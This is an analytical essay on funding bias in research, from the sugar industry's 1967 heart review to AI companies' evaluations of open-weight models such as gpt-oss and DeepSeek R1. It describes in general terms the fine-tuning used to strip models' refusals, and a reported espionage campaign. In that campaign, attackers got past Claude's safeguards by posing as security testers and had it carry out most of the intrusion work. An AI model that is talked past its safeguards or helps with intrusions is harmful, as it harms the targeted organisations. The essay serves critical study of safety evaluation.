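Every industry-funded review reached a conclusion that suited the industry paying for it. All four reviews funded by competitors concluded against diet drinks. If they had been as likely to do so as the 23 reviews without declared industry funding, the chance of all four doing so would have been only about 1.5%. That calculation assumes the four were independent, which may not be true of reviews funded by the same industry. Only two of the four had clearly unfavourable results to support their conclusions, and the researchers could not classify the results of the other two.

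Mandrioli and colleagues concluded that readers should treat funding from competitors as a source of bias, but their own data complicate this. They found undeclared ties between authors and the food industry in many of the 23 reviews that had no declared industry funding. All 14 of these whose authors had ties, declared or not, favoured diet drinks. Of the nine whose authors had no known ties, eight went against diet drinks. (The paper's abstract implies five, but its full table and risk ratio both match eight.) So the competitors' four reviews look biased compared with all 23, but ordinary compared with the nine whose authors had no known ties. The sugar industry may have paid for conclusions that disinterested reviewers were reaching anyway.

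The coding also matters, because Mandrioli and colleagues counted "the evidence is inconclusive" as favourable to diet drinks, which put cautious reviews in the same category as enthusiastic ones.

Other evidence on competitors is even more limited. Lesser and colleagues planned for the possibility of a company funding research on a competing drink, and they describe one such article, funded entirely by industry, that reached an unfavourable conclusion. A study of calcium-channel blockers, a type of heart and blood-pressure drug, found that 96% of the authors who supported the drugs had financial ties to their manufacturers, compared with 37% of the critics, according to an article from CAUT, the Canadian Association of University Teachers. Authors with ties to the makers of competing drugs were also less critical, the opposite of what a simple theory of rivalry predicts. One possible reason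 is that researchers who work with one drug company often work with several.

This evidence consists of four reviews of diet drinks, a single article on another drink, and one study of authors' ties that found the opposite result. There appears to be no review on the scale of Cochrane's that covers companies' research on competitors' hazards. The prediction that such research overstates danger is plausible and has some indirect support from the antipsychotic trials, but nobody has measured the size of the effect.

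### The sugar industry and the 1967 review

A company can also defend its product by drawing attention to the dangers of another. *Sugar Industry and Coronary Heart Disease Research* (2016), by Kearns, Schmidt and Glantz, describes the best-known example, drawing on the files of the Sugar Research Foundation, a trade body. In 1965 the foundation sponsored a review of diet and heart disease by nutrition scientists at Harvard. It set the review's objective, supplied articles for it and received drafts. The *New England Journal of Medicine* published the review in 1967 without mentioning the foundation's role. The review blamed fat and cholesterol for heart disease and played down the evidence against sugar.

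The historians Johns and Oppenheimer (2018) argued in *Was there ever really a "sugar conspiracy"?* that this account had the order of events wrong. According to *Researchers challenge claims that sugar industry shifted blame to fat* (2018), CUNY SPH's summary of their article, the Harvard group had just finished a study funded by the dairy industry. That study found that saturated fat, the kind in butter, raised cholesterol and that sugar had little effect, which went against its sponsor's interests. The sugar industry heard about the findings and paid the scientists to review the literature and develop their ideas. By then the American Heart Association was already advising people to eat less saturated fat, and journals did not require authors to disclose their funding.

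In their reply, *The sugar industry's influence on policy* (2018), Kearns, Schmidt and Apollonio maintained that the Harvard scientists had judged the evidence on sugar by a harsher standard than the evidence on fat, whatever they believed beforehand. They also denied having concluded that the review meaningfully shaped dietary policy. The historians answered that members of the group had told journalists it had, and that nobody had shown the review would have been different without the sugar money. The 2016 paper's abstract also goes further than the reply, suggesting that the industry's research programme "successfully cast doubt" on sugar's hazards.

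The historians make the stronger argument about cause. Scientists who had just published a result that hurt one sponsor are unlikely to have invented a view to please another. One of them, Mark Hegsted, later helped draft national dietary goals that called for a 40% cut in sugar, as the Washington Examiner's *The reality behind the 'Big Sugar' conspiracy theory* pointed out. However, the historians' chronology is less certain than it looked in 2018. *The sugar industry's efforts to manipulate research on fluoride effectiveness and toxicity* reports that the industry had quietly funded Fredrick Stare, the Harvard department's chairman and the review's senior author, since 1944, at first for research on tooth decay.

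Even on the historians' account, the sugar money had a worrying effect. The foundation found scientists who already held a convenient view and helped them publish more of it, a practice that *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) calls industrial selection. The warning about fat was not false, and health authorities still advise people to limit saturated fat, but readers had no equally well-funded review of the case against sugar.

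Artificial sweeteners compete with sugar more directly than fat does. According to *In defense of sugar*, Stare also advised the foundation on sweetener research, but in those projects researchers questioned the sweeteners' effectiveness, not their safety.

### How well the cases match AI

The tobacco and nutrition studies are a guide to what an AI company might publish about the faults of its own products, such as wrong answers or harm to vulnerable users. Bak-Coleman and colleagues argue that technology companies already treat good and bad news differently. In one study of Facebook's benefits to well-being, Meta's researchers accepted results with a p-value below 0.1. (A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least that large if there were no real effect.) Meta's joint studies with academics on the 2020 election were stricter, correcting for the number of outcomes tested. One found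 that leaving the platform reduced votes for Donald Trump by 2.6%, with a p-value of 0.015 before correction and 0.076 after. The researchers treated this result as not significant, though it would have met the 0.1 threshold used in the well-being study. But correcting for many outcomes is good practice, and the studies had different teams and purposes, so the contrast is at most suggestive evidence of a double standard.

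The comparison with drug companies is weaker for dangerous capabilities. A drug company gains nothing from reporting that its drug is toxic, but an AI company that reports that its model can break into computer networks also advertises the model's abilities. Such a report may also support the case for regulation that would burden open-weight developers more than closed ones. An alarming report by a closed-model company about its own models is therefore not necessarily a finding against interest (a result its publisher would commercially prefer not to be true).

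The same link between danger and capability complicates research on rivals. If a closed-model company reports that an open-weight model is nearly as good as its own at finding software flaws, the finding gives regulators a reason to worry, but it also gives customers a reason to switch. The company's interest is clearer when it studies safeguards, because a finding that users can easily remove an open-weight model's refusals makes the model look dangerous without making it look more useful. If commercial interest biases this research, the bias should be easier to detect in work on safeguards and misuse than in tests of capability.

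The antipsychotic trials are the closest match for studies that compare a company's own closed model with an open-weight one. The company chooses the tasks, the settings and how much effort to put into each model, much as a drug company chose its competitor's dose. It can also choose a question whose answer it already knows. Heres and colleagues doubted the value of testing for weight gain when the competitor's drug was already known to cause it and the sponsor's was not. A study showing that nobody can withdraw an open-weight model after release, or that further training removes its refusals, may likewise be accurate but predictable.

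None of these studies gives a number that a reader could apply to an AI company's report. Tobacco companies were defending a product that killed many of its users, so the sevenfold gap in Barnes and Bero's study may be a poor guide to other industries. AI research also differs in who can check it. Bak-Coleman and colleagues worry that technology companies control the data outsiders would need, which is true of closed models. But anyone with enough computing power can download an open-weight model and repeat a rival's test, if the rival has published its methods. A company may have good safety reasons to withhold its methods for tests involving biological weapons.

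## How can a commercial interest change a finding without fraud?

A company can get a favorable result without fraud, meaning invented or altered data, because every study involves choices that have no single right answer. Researchers must decide what to ask, what to compare, how hard to test each model, what counts as danger, which results to publish and how to word the conclusion. Funders then decide who gets money and access for the next study. People can make all of these choices in good faith and still consistently favor the company.

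### Choosing the question

Sound research on a narrow question can still mislead readers. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe a strategy they call industrial distraction, in which a company promotes real research on other causes of a harm its product contributes to. For example, Coca-Cola funded extensive research on inactivity and obesity, and Facebook argued in a study that its users were more responsible than its algorithm for polarisation. Inactivity does contribute to obesity, so the research Coca-Cola funded could be good and still draw attention away from sugar.

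A closed-model company could likewise publish many studies on how easily users can remove an open-weight model's refusals without ever measuring how often attackers get the same help from closed models. Readers would learn a lot about the open model's weaknesses but very little about its marginal risk.

For *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from six US universities and five companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI. With help from an OpenAI model, they classed 1,178 of the papers as safety and reliability research. The companies increasingly focused on work done before release, such as testing models and training them to behave as intended, and gave less attention to bias in models' answers. About 4% of all the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' covered high-risk uses and problems of deployed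 AI, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and copyright.

Strauss and colleagues write that companies "severely neglect" these risks, which is strong wording for a gap between 4% and 6%. The gap also depends on the topic. After dividing credit for joint papers, they counted 53 university papers on misinformation and 8 company papers. On accuracy, which includes false statements and coding errors, they counted 28 university papers and 24 company papers, although universities published more than twice as many papers overall. Companies therefore studied accuracy about twice as often, relative to their output. That also fits a commercial explanation, since customers notice wrong answers and companies must fix them to keep selling. The counts rely on keywords in titles and abstracts and leave out system cards, the reports that developers publish alongside new models, which often cover misuse.

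*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) examined 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences and identified funders from the acknowledgements. The share with industry funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. The median industry-funded paper had 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with other funding and 10 for papers that named no funder. Industry-funded papers also cited a slightly narrower range of fields. Their ten most-cited fields received 77% of their citations, compared with 75% and 72% for the other two groups. Acknowledgements probably miss much of the research by companies' own staff, who may have no outside grant to mention.

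The two studies show that companies favour some topics and that other researchers cite industry-funded work heavily. Neither measured whether the findings tended to suit the companies' interests, and a company could choose its topics for commercial reasons and still report every result fairly.

### Choosing the comparator

Facebook employees reported that hate speech fell substantially after the company banned several key accounts at the same time. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that hate speech had surged on all platforms during the 2020 protests and then declined, so some of the fall might have happened without the ban. To separate the ban's effect from the wider decline, a study would need to compare Facebook with similar platforms that had banned nobody.

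The choice of baseline matters for open-weight models, as it did for K3. Suppose novices complete 20% of a harmful task with no help, 30% with a search engine and 35% with the model. The model's uplift is 15 percentage points over no help but only 5 over a search engine. Both figures are correct, and a company that wanted to make the model look dangerous could report the larger one. Evaluators can also compare the model with older open-weight models or with a closed model, either as customers use it or with its safeguards switched off. OpenAI had to make this choice for its open-weight model, gpt-oss.

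The right comparator depends on the purpose. A government deciding whether to allow a model's release needs to know what attackers could already do without that model, while a hospital choosing between two models needs to compare those two. A comparator deserves suspicion when it does not fit the decision the study is meant to inform.

### Deciding how hard to test

Elicitation is the effort evaluators make to get the best performance from a model. They can write better instructions, connect the model to software tools, train it further or let it try again. A model that succeeds on 10% of attempts will succeed at least once in ten independent attempts about 65% of the time. An evaluator who allows one model ten attempts and another only one can therefore make equally capable models look very different.

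Almost everyone already uses the large social media platforms, so experimenters usually test for harm by asking people to stop for a short time and seeing whether they feel better. Bak-Coleman and colleagues argue that these experiments may understate harm, because depression or extremism that builds up over years is unlikely to disappear within a few weeks. But researchers often have no better option, and an outsider cannot easily tell whether they chose the design for a convenient result or for practical reasons.

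A closed-model company's interest could bias elicitation in either direction. Its engineers know how to get good results from their own model and may run a rival's with default settings, which makes the rival look weaker than it is. If they want to show that an open-weight model is dangerous, they may spend weeks retraining it to remove its refusals, then compare it with their own model with every safeguard in place. Some of this unequal treatment is justified, because attackers can retrain an open-weight model and have much less freedom with a closed one. But attackers also work hard to trick closed models into helping them, so a fair comparison would include a similar effort to trick the closed model and would report the time and computing power used on each.

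### Deciding what counts as danger

Twitter, now X, tested whether fact-checking notes written by its users could slow the spread of misinformation. Its researchers measured how much engagement with a post fell after a note appeared, and found a meaningful effect. According to Bak-Coleman and colleagues, most of the sharing happened before the notes appeared, so measuring total sharing would have led to a very different conclusion. The notes worked by the measure Twitter chose, but it was a poor measure of how much misinformation they prevented.

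Researchers who test an AI model for biological risk face a similar choice. They could call a model dangerous if it answers any question about a hazardous virus correctly, if it outscores experts on a written test, or if novices who use it do better at real laboratory work. A model could easily outscore the experts without helping novices in the laboratory. Someone who chooses the threshold after seeing the results can classify almost any model as dangerous or not.

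A low threshold is defensible when a missed danger could kill many people and a false alarm would do much less harm. The company should then apply the same threshold to its own models. It also has to check that the test measures danger. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) cites a review which found that many tests meant to show whether AI systems are harmless mostly reflected their general capabilities. A difference between an open-weight model and a closed one on such a test might reflect capability more than safety.

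### Choosing which results to publish

Suppose a company runs five independent tests on a harmless open-weight model, and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm. The chance that all five correctly find nothing is 0.95⁵, or 77.4%, so the company will get at least one false alarm 22.6% of the time. If it publishes only alarms, it will report a danger in more than a fifth of the harmless models it tests and publish nothing about the rest, all without misreporting a number. Readers could allow for this if they knew the company had run five tests.

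Results can also go unpublished without anyone hiding them. Around 1980, British researchers gave lorcainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, to patients who had just had heart attacks. Nine of the 48 patients on the drug died, compared with one of the 47 on a placebo. The researchers had not planned to study deaths and attributed the difference to chance. John Hampton, one of the team, later wrote in the James Lind Library that several journals rejected their paper and the team lost interest, while the manufacturer dropped the drug for unrelated commercial reasons. The team did not publish the results until 1993, after larger trials had shown that similar drugs were killing patients.

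The best-documented cases of technology companies holding back research involve harms from their own products. In 2020 Meta's scientists worked with the survey firm Nielsen on a study called Project Mercury. People who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness, according to internal documents described by Carrier Management (2025), an insurance industry publication. Horwitz (2025) reported for Reuters, in *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege*, that US school districts suing Meta allege it then called off further work instead of publishing.

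Meta replied that it had stopped the study because the methods were flawed, according to HackerNoon's *Meta accused of burying research that linked Facebook usage to teen depression*. Internally, staff had blamed the result on the "media narrative" about Facebook, though one insisted that the evidence was valid. The objection is reasonable, because people who have read that Facebook is bad for them may expect to feel better without it, and participants in such a study always know they have quit. But Meta could have published the study and described this flaw. It is also unclear whether the company would have worried as much about the methods if people had felt worse without Facebook.

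*Meta settles federal trial over claims Facebook, Instagram addict children* (Sorace, 2026) reports that Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $17.1 billion to settle claims by 29 states that it had designed Facebook and Instagram to addict children and had broken privacy laws. The settlement came during a trial over whether Meta had hidden or played down harm to minors, according to Law360's *Meta Makes $17B Deal With States Over Child Harms*. A settlement does not establish that the allegations were true.

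Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe another such dispute, in which four Meta employees gave Congress documents to support their claim that the company had deleted evidence of risks to children who used its virtual-reality products. Meta said that any deletions would have been to protect minors' privacy. Companies may also publish nothing about a public failure. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat, an AI assistant for browsing the web, threatened some users. Casper and colleagues write that Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause.

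When a closed-model company studies open-weight models, a reassuring result is commercially inconvenient. Its researchers might find, for example, that a model with its refusals removed gave novices no useful help. Such a result could easily go unpublished. Employees have less reason to leak it than to leak evidence that their employer's product hurts children, and journal editors may find it dull. Safety concerns can have the opposite effect, because a company may withhold its most alarming results to avoid helping attackers.

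### Wording the conclusion

The last choice within a study is how to describe what it found. The Cochrane review showed that in medicine, conclusions match results less often when industry is the sponsor, but authors can also overstate their results without any commercial motive. The full title of the study by Gnewuch and Ruas attributes "greater insularity" to papers funded by large technology companies, meaning that these papers tend to cite one another. The study found that this tendency was even stronger among publicly funded papers and among unfunded ones, so the title alone would give readers the wrong comparison.

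From the same data on an open-weight model, a cautious researcher might write that "after retraining, the model answered more questions about pathogens correctly than a search engine did", while a bolder one might write that "the model can help terrorists build biological weapons". The bolder claim might be true, but it assumes that correct answers were what terrorists lacked, which the test did not examine. Press releases and policy briefs have less room for qualifications than papers do, so the bolder version is more likely to reach policymakers.

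### Funding and access

A company can bias a whole field without changing any researcher's mind by funding researchers who already lean the company's way, a practice called industrial selection. Holman and Bruner (2017) explain in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* that the money lets these researchers run more studies, which brings them influence and lets them train more of the next generation.

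Their example is the group of heart drugs that included lorcainide. In the late 1970s cardiologists disagreed about how to test these drugs. Bernard Lown's group at Harvard treated only high-risk patients and counted deaths. Other researchers, including Joel Morganroth, measured whether the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats, which took days or weeks instead of years and cost far less. Manufacturers funded the quicker method. They also arranged for Morganroth to chair a conference on how the US Food and Drug Administration should evaluate the drugs. The quicker method became standard, even among researchers without industry money. When one of its early supporters found signs of deadly side effects and began testing more rigorously, companies cancelled his contracts.

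A large trial showed in 1989 that the drugs increased the risk of death. By one estimate, the drugs had killed at least tens of thousands of people. Yet Holman and Bruner found no sign that the money had corrupted Morganroth, who had held the same views before companies began to fund him. Many industry-funded researchers also played leading roles in the 1989 trial.

To check that unconscious bias was not secretly doing the work, Holman and Bruner simulated a community of 20 perfectly honest researchers. Each chooses between no treatment, which succeeds 50% of the time, and a drug that succeeds 45% of the time. The simulation then repeats these steps:

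1. Each researcher tests whichever option looks better so far, shares the results with colleagues and updates their beliefs. Methods differ, so some researchers measure a higher success rate for the drug than others do.
2. A company pays for extra trials by anyone whose method makes the drug look better than it is by more than a set margin.
3. Now and then a researcher leaves, and a newcomer copies the method of an existing member. Members who run more trials are more likely to be copied.

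The more funding the company provided, the less likely the community was to settle on the right answer. Funding had no such effect when everyone used the same method, because the company then couldn't select researchers by their method. Adding an independent funder could also make things worse if it supported the most productive researchers, because much of its money then went to people whom the company had made productive. The community did better when the independent funder ignored company-funded trials in judging productivity.

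The simulation shows that industrial selection can happen, but not how common it is. It also assumes that the drug is worse than no treatment. If the drug were better, the same process would help the community find the truth.

Funding can change the share of studies that find open-weight models dangerous, even if no researcher changes a method or a result. Suppose two groups of researchers use different but honest methods. One retrains each model to remove its refusals and finds danger in 60% of its studies. The other tests models as released and finds danger in 20%. If funders divide their money evenly and each group runs studies in proportion to its funding, 40% of all studies report danger. If the first group's share of the funding rises to 80%, the figure becomes 52% (0.8 × 60% plus 0.2 × 20%). The new figure is not necessarily less accurate, because if most attackers would retrain a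 model before using it, the extra money has gone to the more realistic method.

A company can do the same by hiring people who already worry about misuse. Companies that favour open models can just as easily fund or hire people whose methods tend to find little danger. Outsiders may not know who received money, because the norms for disclosing industry funding in technology research are lenient, according to Bak-Coleman and colleagues.

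Companies can also influence findings by controlling access to their models. Strauss and colleagues write that academic partnerships with AI companies typically come with tight limits and require company approval before publication. Anyone can test an open-weight model, but a researcher who wants to compare it with a closed model without safeguards needs help from the closed model's developer, who can choose whom to help.

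### What limits the bias

Reputation gives companies a reason to be careful. A company that wants governments to trust its safety tests would lose influence if others showed that it had raised a false alarm about a competitor. But reputation works best against errors that outsiders can see, and they may never recognize a convenient comparator or an unpublished test as an error. Even serious consequences can take years, as with Meta's settlement, which came six years after Project Mercury.

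Many AI companies employ people who care about safety and are willing to criticise their employers. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources to report employees' fears about their own companies' strongest models. These warnings could delay profitable releases, so they are hard to explain as marketing.

Criticising an AI company from within can be risky. Wilkins (2026), in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*, described a dispute at Google DeepMind over contracts that forbid employees to disparage the company. According to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026), Google said that it does not apply the restriction to former employees and has changed its contracts for new employees, but researchers want the old contracts changed too. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI's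 chief executive, Sam Altman, criticised a board member, Helen Toner, for co-writing a safety paper that implicitly criticised the company. OpenAI also parted with three researchers in 2026, saying they had mishandled sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). Its statement does not connect their departure with safety criticism.

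Safety-minded staff are more likely to stop a company from hiding the dangers of its own models than from exaggerating the dangers of open-weight ones. Someone who joined a company out of fear of catastrophic misuse may readily accept an alarming result about an open-weight model, which nobody can withdraw once it is released. They would be sincere, and might be right, but would be less likely to ask whether the model was compared against a fair baseline.

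Rivals, such as developers of open-weight models and the companies that sell chips to run them, have a motive to question an alarming finding because they benefit if it is wrong, and they can afford to repeat the test. If a test with a 5% false-alarm rate wrongly flagged a harmless model, an independent repeat would find nothing 95% of the time. Repeating a test exactly would not expose an unfair comparator or a badly chosen threshold, because the rival would get the same misleading answer. To expose those flaws, the rival would have to design a better test, and its own commercial interest could influence the design.

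## What have closed-model companies reported about open-weight models?

When OpenAI released its open-weight model, gpt-oss, in August 2025, it also published a study of how dangerous the model could become if someone retrained it to do harm. OpenAI wanted to release gpt-oss, so it stood to gain from finding little danger. OpenAI and other closed-model companies usually have the opposite interest when they describe the models of competitors such as DeepSeek and Moonshot.

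### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) retrained gpt-oss to stop it refusing unsafe requests and to make it as capable as they could at dangerous tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Developers of other open-weight models had reported how often their models refused such requests, but the researchers objected that those tests cover only the released version, which a determined attacker will retrain. They assumed an attacker with technical skill and at least a million dollars for computing, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch.

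They then compared the tuned model with three baselines:

- **A closed model.** OpenAI's o3, in a version that does not refuse, stood in for what an attacker might get by tricking a closed model into helping.
- **Open-weight rivals.** These were DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking.
- **Human experts.** For biology, OpenAI used the scores of scientists with PhDs and laboratory experience.

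OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High" capability, the level at which its safety policy requires stronger precautions. In biology, a model reaches High if it meaningfully helps novices create known biological threats. A tuned gpt-oss that scored below o3 would presumably be below High too.

On OpenAI's own biology tests, the tuned model came out as follows:

| Test | What it measures | Compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight rivals |
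|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge | Facts known mainly to people in the field | One point higher | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Finding errors in published laboratory protocols | Lower | Slightly above R1-0528 |
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | Lower | Too close to all three to separate |
| TroubleshootingBench | Finding errors in unpublished protocols | Lower | Clearly higher |

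No model reached the experts' threshold on either protocol test. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) showed o3 ahead on Tacit Knowledge too. Its results came from the final release version, while the study used a near-final one.

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, helped run four more tests. On average, the tuned model scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points above R1-0528 with web browsing, according to Wallace and colleagues. The model card's summary of SecureBio's findings, however, places the tuned model below o3 "in overall reliability and depth". Both may be accurate, because the card also covers longer design tasks and attempts by people to draw out harmful answers. But OpenAI's tests are stronger evidence than these four that tuned gpt-oss stayed below o3.

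Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out too late for SecureBio to include, so OpenAI made those comparisons on its own. OpenAI wrote that the two new models had advanced so far that gpt-oss no longer added significantly to what open-weight models could do in biology. OpenAI's estimate of the marginal risk therefore fell partly because competitors released stronger models while it was still testing gpt-oss.

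Wallace and colleagues recognised a danger in this reasoning. If every developer shows only that its model is slightly more capable than the last one released, models could gradually become dangerous without any single release looking reckless. They recommended that developers also consider a model's absolute risk.

The study's cybersecurity tests compared gpt-oss only with o3, so they do not show what gpt-oss could do that other open-weight models could not. On professional-level hacking contests, the tuned model scored three percentage points below o3. Neither model could complete any of five simulated network attacks without hints. Such results quickly become outdated. In July 2026, government testers saw Kimi K3 complete a different simulated attack in one of ten attempts, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

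### A comparison tilted against release

Wallace and colleagues tuned only their own model. They tested the rival open-weight models as released, and acknowledged that this underestimated the worst those models could do. The rival models also could not browse the web on the Gryphon test, while OpenAI's models could.

This makes the added danger of gpt-oss look larger than it was. If the same tuning had raised R1-0528's average on the SecureBio tests by five points, it would have closed the gap with gpt-oss. The error worked against OpenAI's interest in releasing the model, so its conclusion that gpt-oss added little danger is more convincing than if the rivals had received the extra effort. In the most equal comparison, with gpt-oss untuned and without browsing, at least one rival scored at or near its level on most tests.

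The researchers probably treated the models unequally for a practical reason, since they said they lacked the capacity to tune every model. The unequal treatment also had an upside for OpenAI, because high scores on scientific questions make gpt-oss look like a better product than its Chinese rivals.

The bias runs the other way on whether gpt-oss was dangerous in absolute terms, because any weakness in OpenAI's tuning would make the model look safer than it was. Wallace and colleagues admitted that their training data was small and incomplete, that their tools were simple and that other methods might bring out more capability. The finding that gpt-oss was little more dangerous than its rivals is therefore more reliable than the finding that no attacker could bring it to the High level.

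### What the outside reviewers asked for

Before the release, OpenAI asked SecureBio, METR (a nonprofit that evaluates AI models) and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its methods. The reviewers received an early draft and some unpublished details, and could question OpenAI's researchers for an hour. OpenAI acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations, including 9 of the 12 they had marked as most urgent.

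METR's *gpt-oss methodology review* (2025) describes its share of these, 17 recommendations with six marked urgent. METR asked OpenAI to:

- check that ProtocolQA gave reliable scores;
- tune the model on material closer to what ProtocolQA measures;
- show how scores changed when the model had more computing power to answer;
- state what it assumed about attackers' money, skill and data;
- report refusals before and after tuning, so that readers could tell them apart from inability;
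- publish clear criteria for deciding when a model reaches High.

METR considered the first five done. On the criteria, OpenAI first said it decides through "a holistic process" that weighs test results alongside threats and safeguards. When METR raised this again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology but did not disclose them or explain how it had registered them, so readers cannot tell what score would have stopped the release.

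The missing criteria matter because the decision was closer than "below High" suggests. According to METR, o3 had beaten the expert baseline on three of OpenAI's four biology tests, all but ProtocolQA. OpenAI was already treating a newer closed model, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology.

One outside recommendation was to drop ProtocolQA from the criteria because it covers real laboratory troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI kept the test, saying it provided a safety signal that no other test did. This suited the company because o3 had failed the test, but there was also a sound reason to keep it. o3 also scored below the experts on the new TroubleshootingBench, so the classification did not depend on ProtocolQA alone.

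OpenAI also declined to estimate how far an open-weight model could fill the gaps left by closed models' refusals. It replied that the exercise would reveal little because closed models rarely refused its test questions, most of which were harmless substitutes for dangerous ones. That is a fair answer about those tests, but attackers who get refusals from closed models are among the people an open-weight release might help most, and the study does not directly measure that help.

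METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account. OpenAI accepted only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days, and did not ask METR whether releasing the weights was wise. METR wrote that OpenAI's review had not changed its conclusions, but METR did have to remove a passage about the undisclosed thresholds that compared an early draft of the study with the published version.

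Outsiders can check part of the work because gpt-oss and the rival models can be downloaded and some of the tests are public. OpenAI sensibly kept the tuned model and its most hazardous questions private. Repeating the full study would take new questions and a budget that few academic groups have.

### Anthropic on DeepSeek

Anthropic gave much less detail about its tests of R1, the open-weight model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. The following month, Amodei told Jordan Schneider of the newsletter ChinaTalk that DeepSeek had done "the worst of basically any model we'd ever tested" on a national security test. The test concerned information about biological weapons that is hard to find through Google or in textbooks, and he said the model had no blocks at all against producing it.

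He did not give scores, describe the questions or name the other models. By "the worst" he evidently meant the least likely to refuse, so it is unclear whether the answers were correct or would have helped anyone build a weapon. He immediately added that he did not think "today's models are literally dangerous in this way", though they might be later that year or the next.

Anthropic had a clear commercial interest in the comparison. DeepSeek had just become one of the few companies with near-frontier models, and in the same interview Amodei called for a ban on selling it another Nvidia chip, the H20. But he told Schneider that Anthropic's main competitors were strong models, open or closed, and that whether the weights were available was mostly "a red herring". He did not use the result to attack open weights. Some Chinese readers were still suspicious. One commentator, translated in ChinaTalk's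 *China on Dario, DeepSeeking Truth, Ali + DeepSeek*, warned against people who use AI safety as a shield for "technological hegemony".

In September 2025, Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, reported a test of R1-0528, the updated version of R1 that DeepSeek had released in May, in written answers to a committee of the US House of Representatives (Clark, 2025, *Questions for the Record*). Anthropic asked the model 24 expert-level questions about biological weapons, all of which specialists had rated as concerning. R1-0528 refused 4 of them, while two Claude 4 models refused 13 and 12.

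The difference is probably real. If two models were equally likely to refuse and each answer were independent, chance would produce a gap as large as 13 to 4 only about 1.5% of the time. But the Claude models also answered about half of the questions. The congresswoman who had asked about R1 wrote that models like Claude "consistently refuse those same requests", but Clark's figures do not support that.

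The figures also indicate that R1-0528 had some blocks, although it was a later version than the one Amodei had described as having none. OpenAI's researchers had to use special prompts to get past its refusals when they tested it on biological threats. By mid-2025, DeepSeek's model had some safeguards, but they were apparently weaker than Claude's.

Clark also wrote that the R1 models did not have capabilities that would create "materially new national security risks", which did not help Anthropic's case for action against DeepSeek. R1-0528 had made little progress on biology and lagged behind the US frontier by about six months in most areas. Anthropic had less reason to avoid reporting the lag, because it made Claude look like the better model to potential customers.

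Elsewhere in the same document, Clark argued that R1-0528 could help attackers with requests that safer models would refuse. The two statements are compatible if the model did help attackers, but no more than other sources could. A reader who saw only the refusal counts would be more alarmed than one who saw both.

The answers included policy requests that would benefit Anthropic. Clark asked Congress to tighten chip controls, fund government testing of all frontier models, and make it easier for agencies to buy AI services, so that every federal worker could have an AI assistant. He also acknowledged that the government knew more about national security than Anthropic did, and said it should develop tests that people on all sides would accept as legitimate. Anthropic would have little reason to ask for such tests if it wanted only its own alarming results to count.

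The interview and the written answers include no test questions, transcripts or accuracy scores. Anthropic had good reason not to publish questions about making biological weapons, but nobody can repeat the test without them or a close substitute. Anthropic could more safely have explained how the specialists made their ratings, whether the models' answers were correct, and whether the Claude models ran with the extra filters that protect its public service.

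Refusal counts are also a poor measure of how much an open-weight model could help a serious attacker, who could retrain it to stop refusing, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. They are a better measure of how much it could help casual users, who run the model without modifying it.

### The espionage report and LeCun's charge

Anthropic's most disputed warning, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), was about its own product. It reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to attack about 30 organisations in September 2025. A handful of the intrusions succeeded. The attackers got past Claude's safeguards by pretending to work for security firms testing clients' defences. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work by itself, while people chose the targets and approved the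 main steps.

US Senator Chris Murphy responded by calling for tougher regulation of AI, according to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told Murphy that he was being played. LeCun wrote that companies were frightening people with "dubious studies" "so that open-source models are regulated out of existence", according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Unveils AI-Driven Online Espionage Plot, But Meta's AI Expert Disagrees*. LeCun also had a stake, since Meta had released open-weight models. He later founded an open-source AI company, AMI Labs, as TechCentral.ie reported.

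The complaint about the quality of the evidence has some merit. Anthropic published no indicators of compromise, which are traces such as internet addresses or file signatures that security teams normally share so that others can recognise the same attacker. One security consultant, quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*, called the report "90% Flex 10% Value". Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* reported that specialists disagreed about how autonomous the operation had been.

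The 80 to 90 percent figure is especially hard to assess. Anthropic based it on the number and timing of requests, which sometimes came several per second, faster than a person could type them. This is good evidence of automation but weaker evidence of how much of the skill came from Claude, because a person who picks the target and approves the break-in may contribute more than a thousand automated scans. Outsiders cannot recalculate the share without the logs, and the victims' names are not public.

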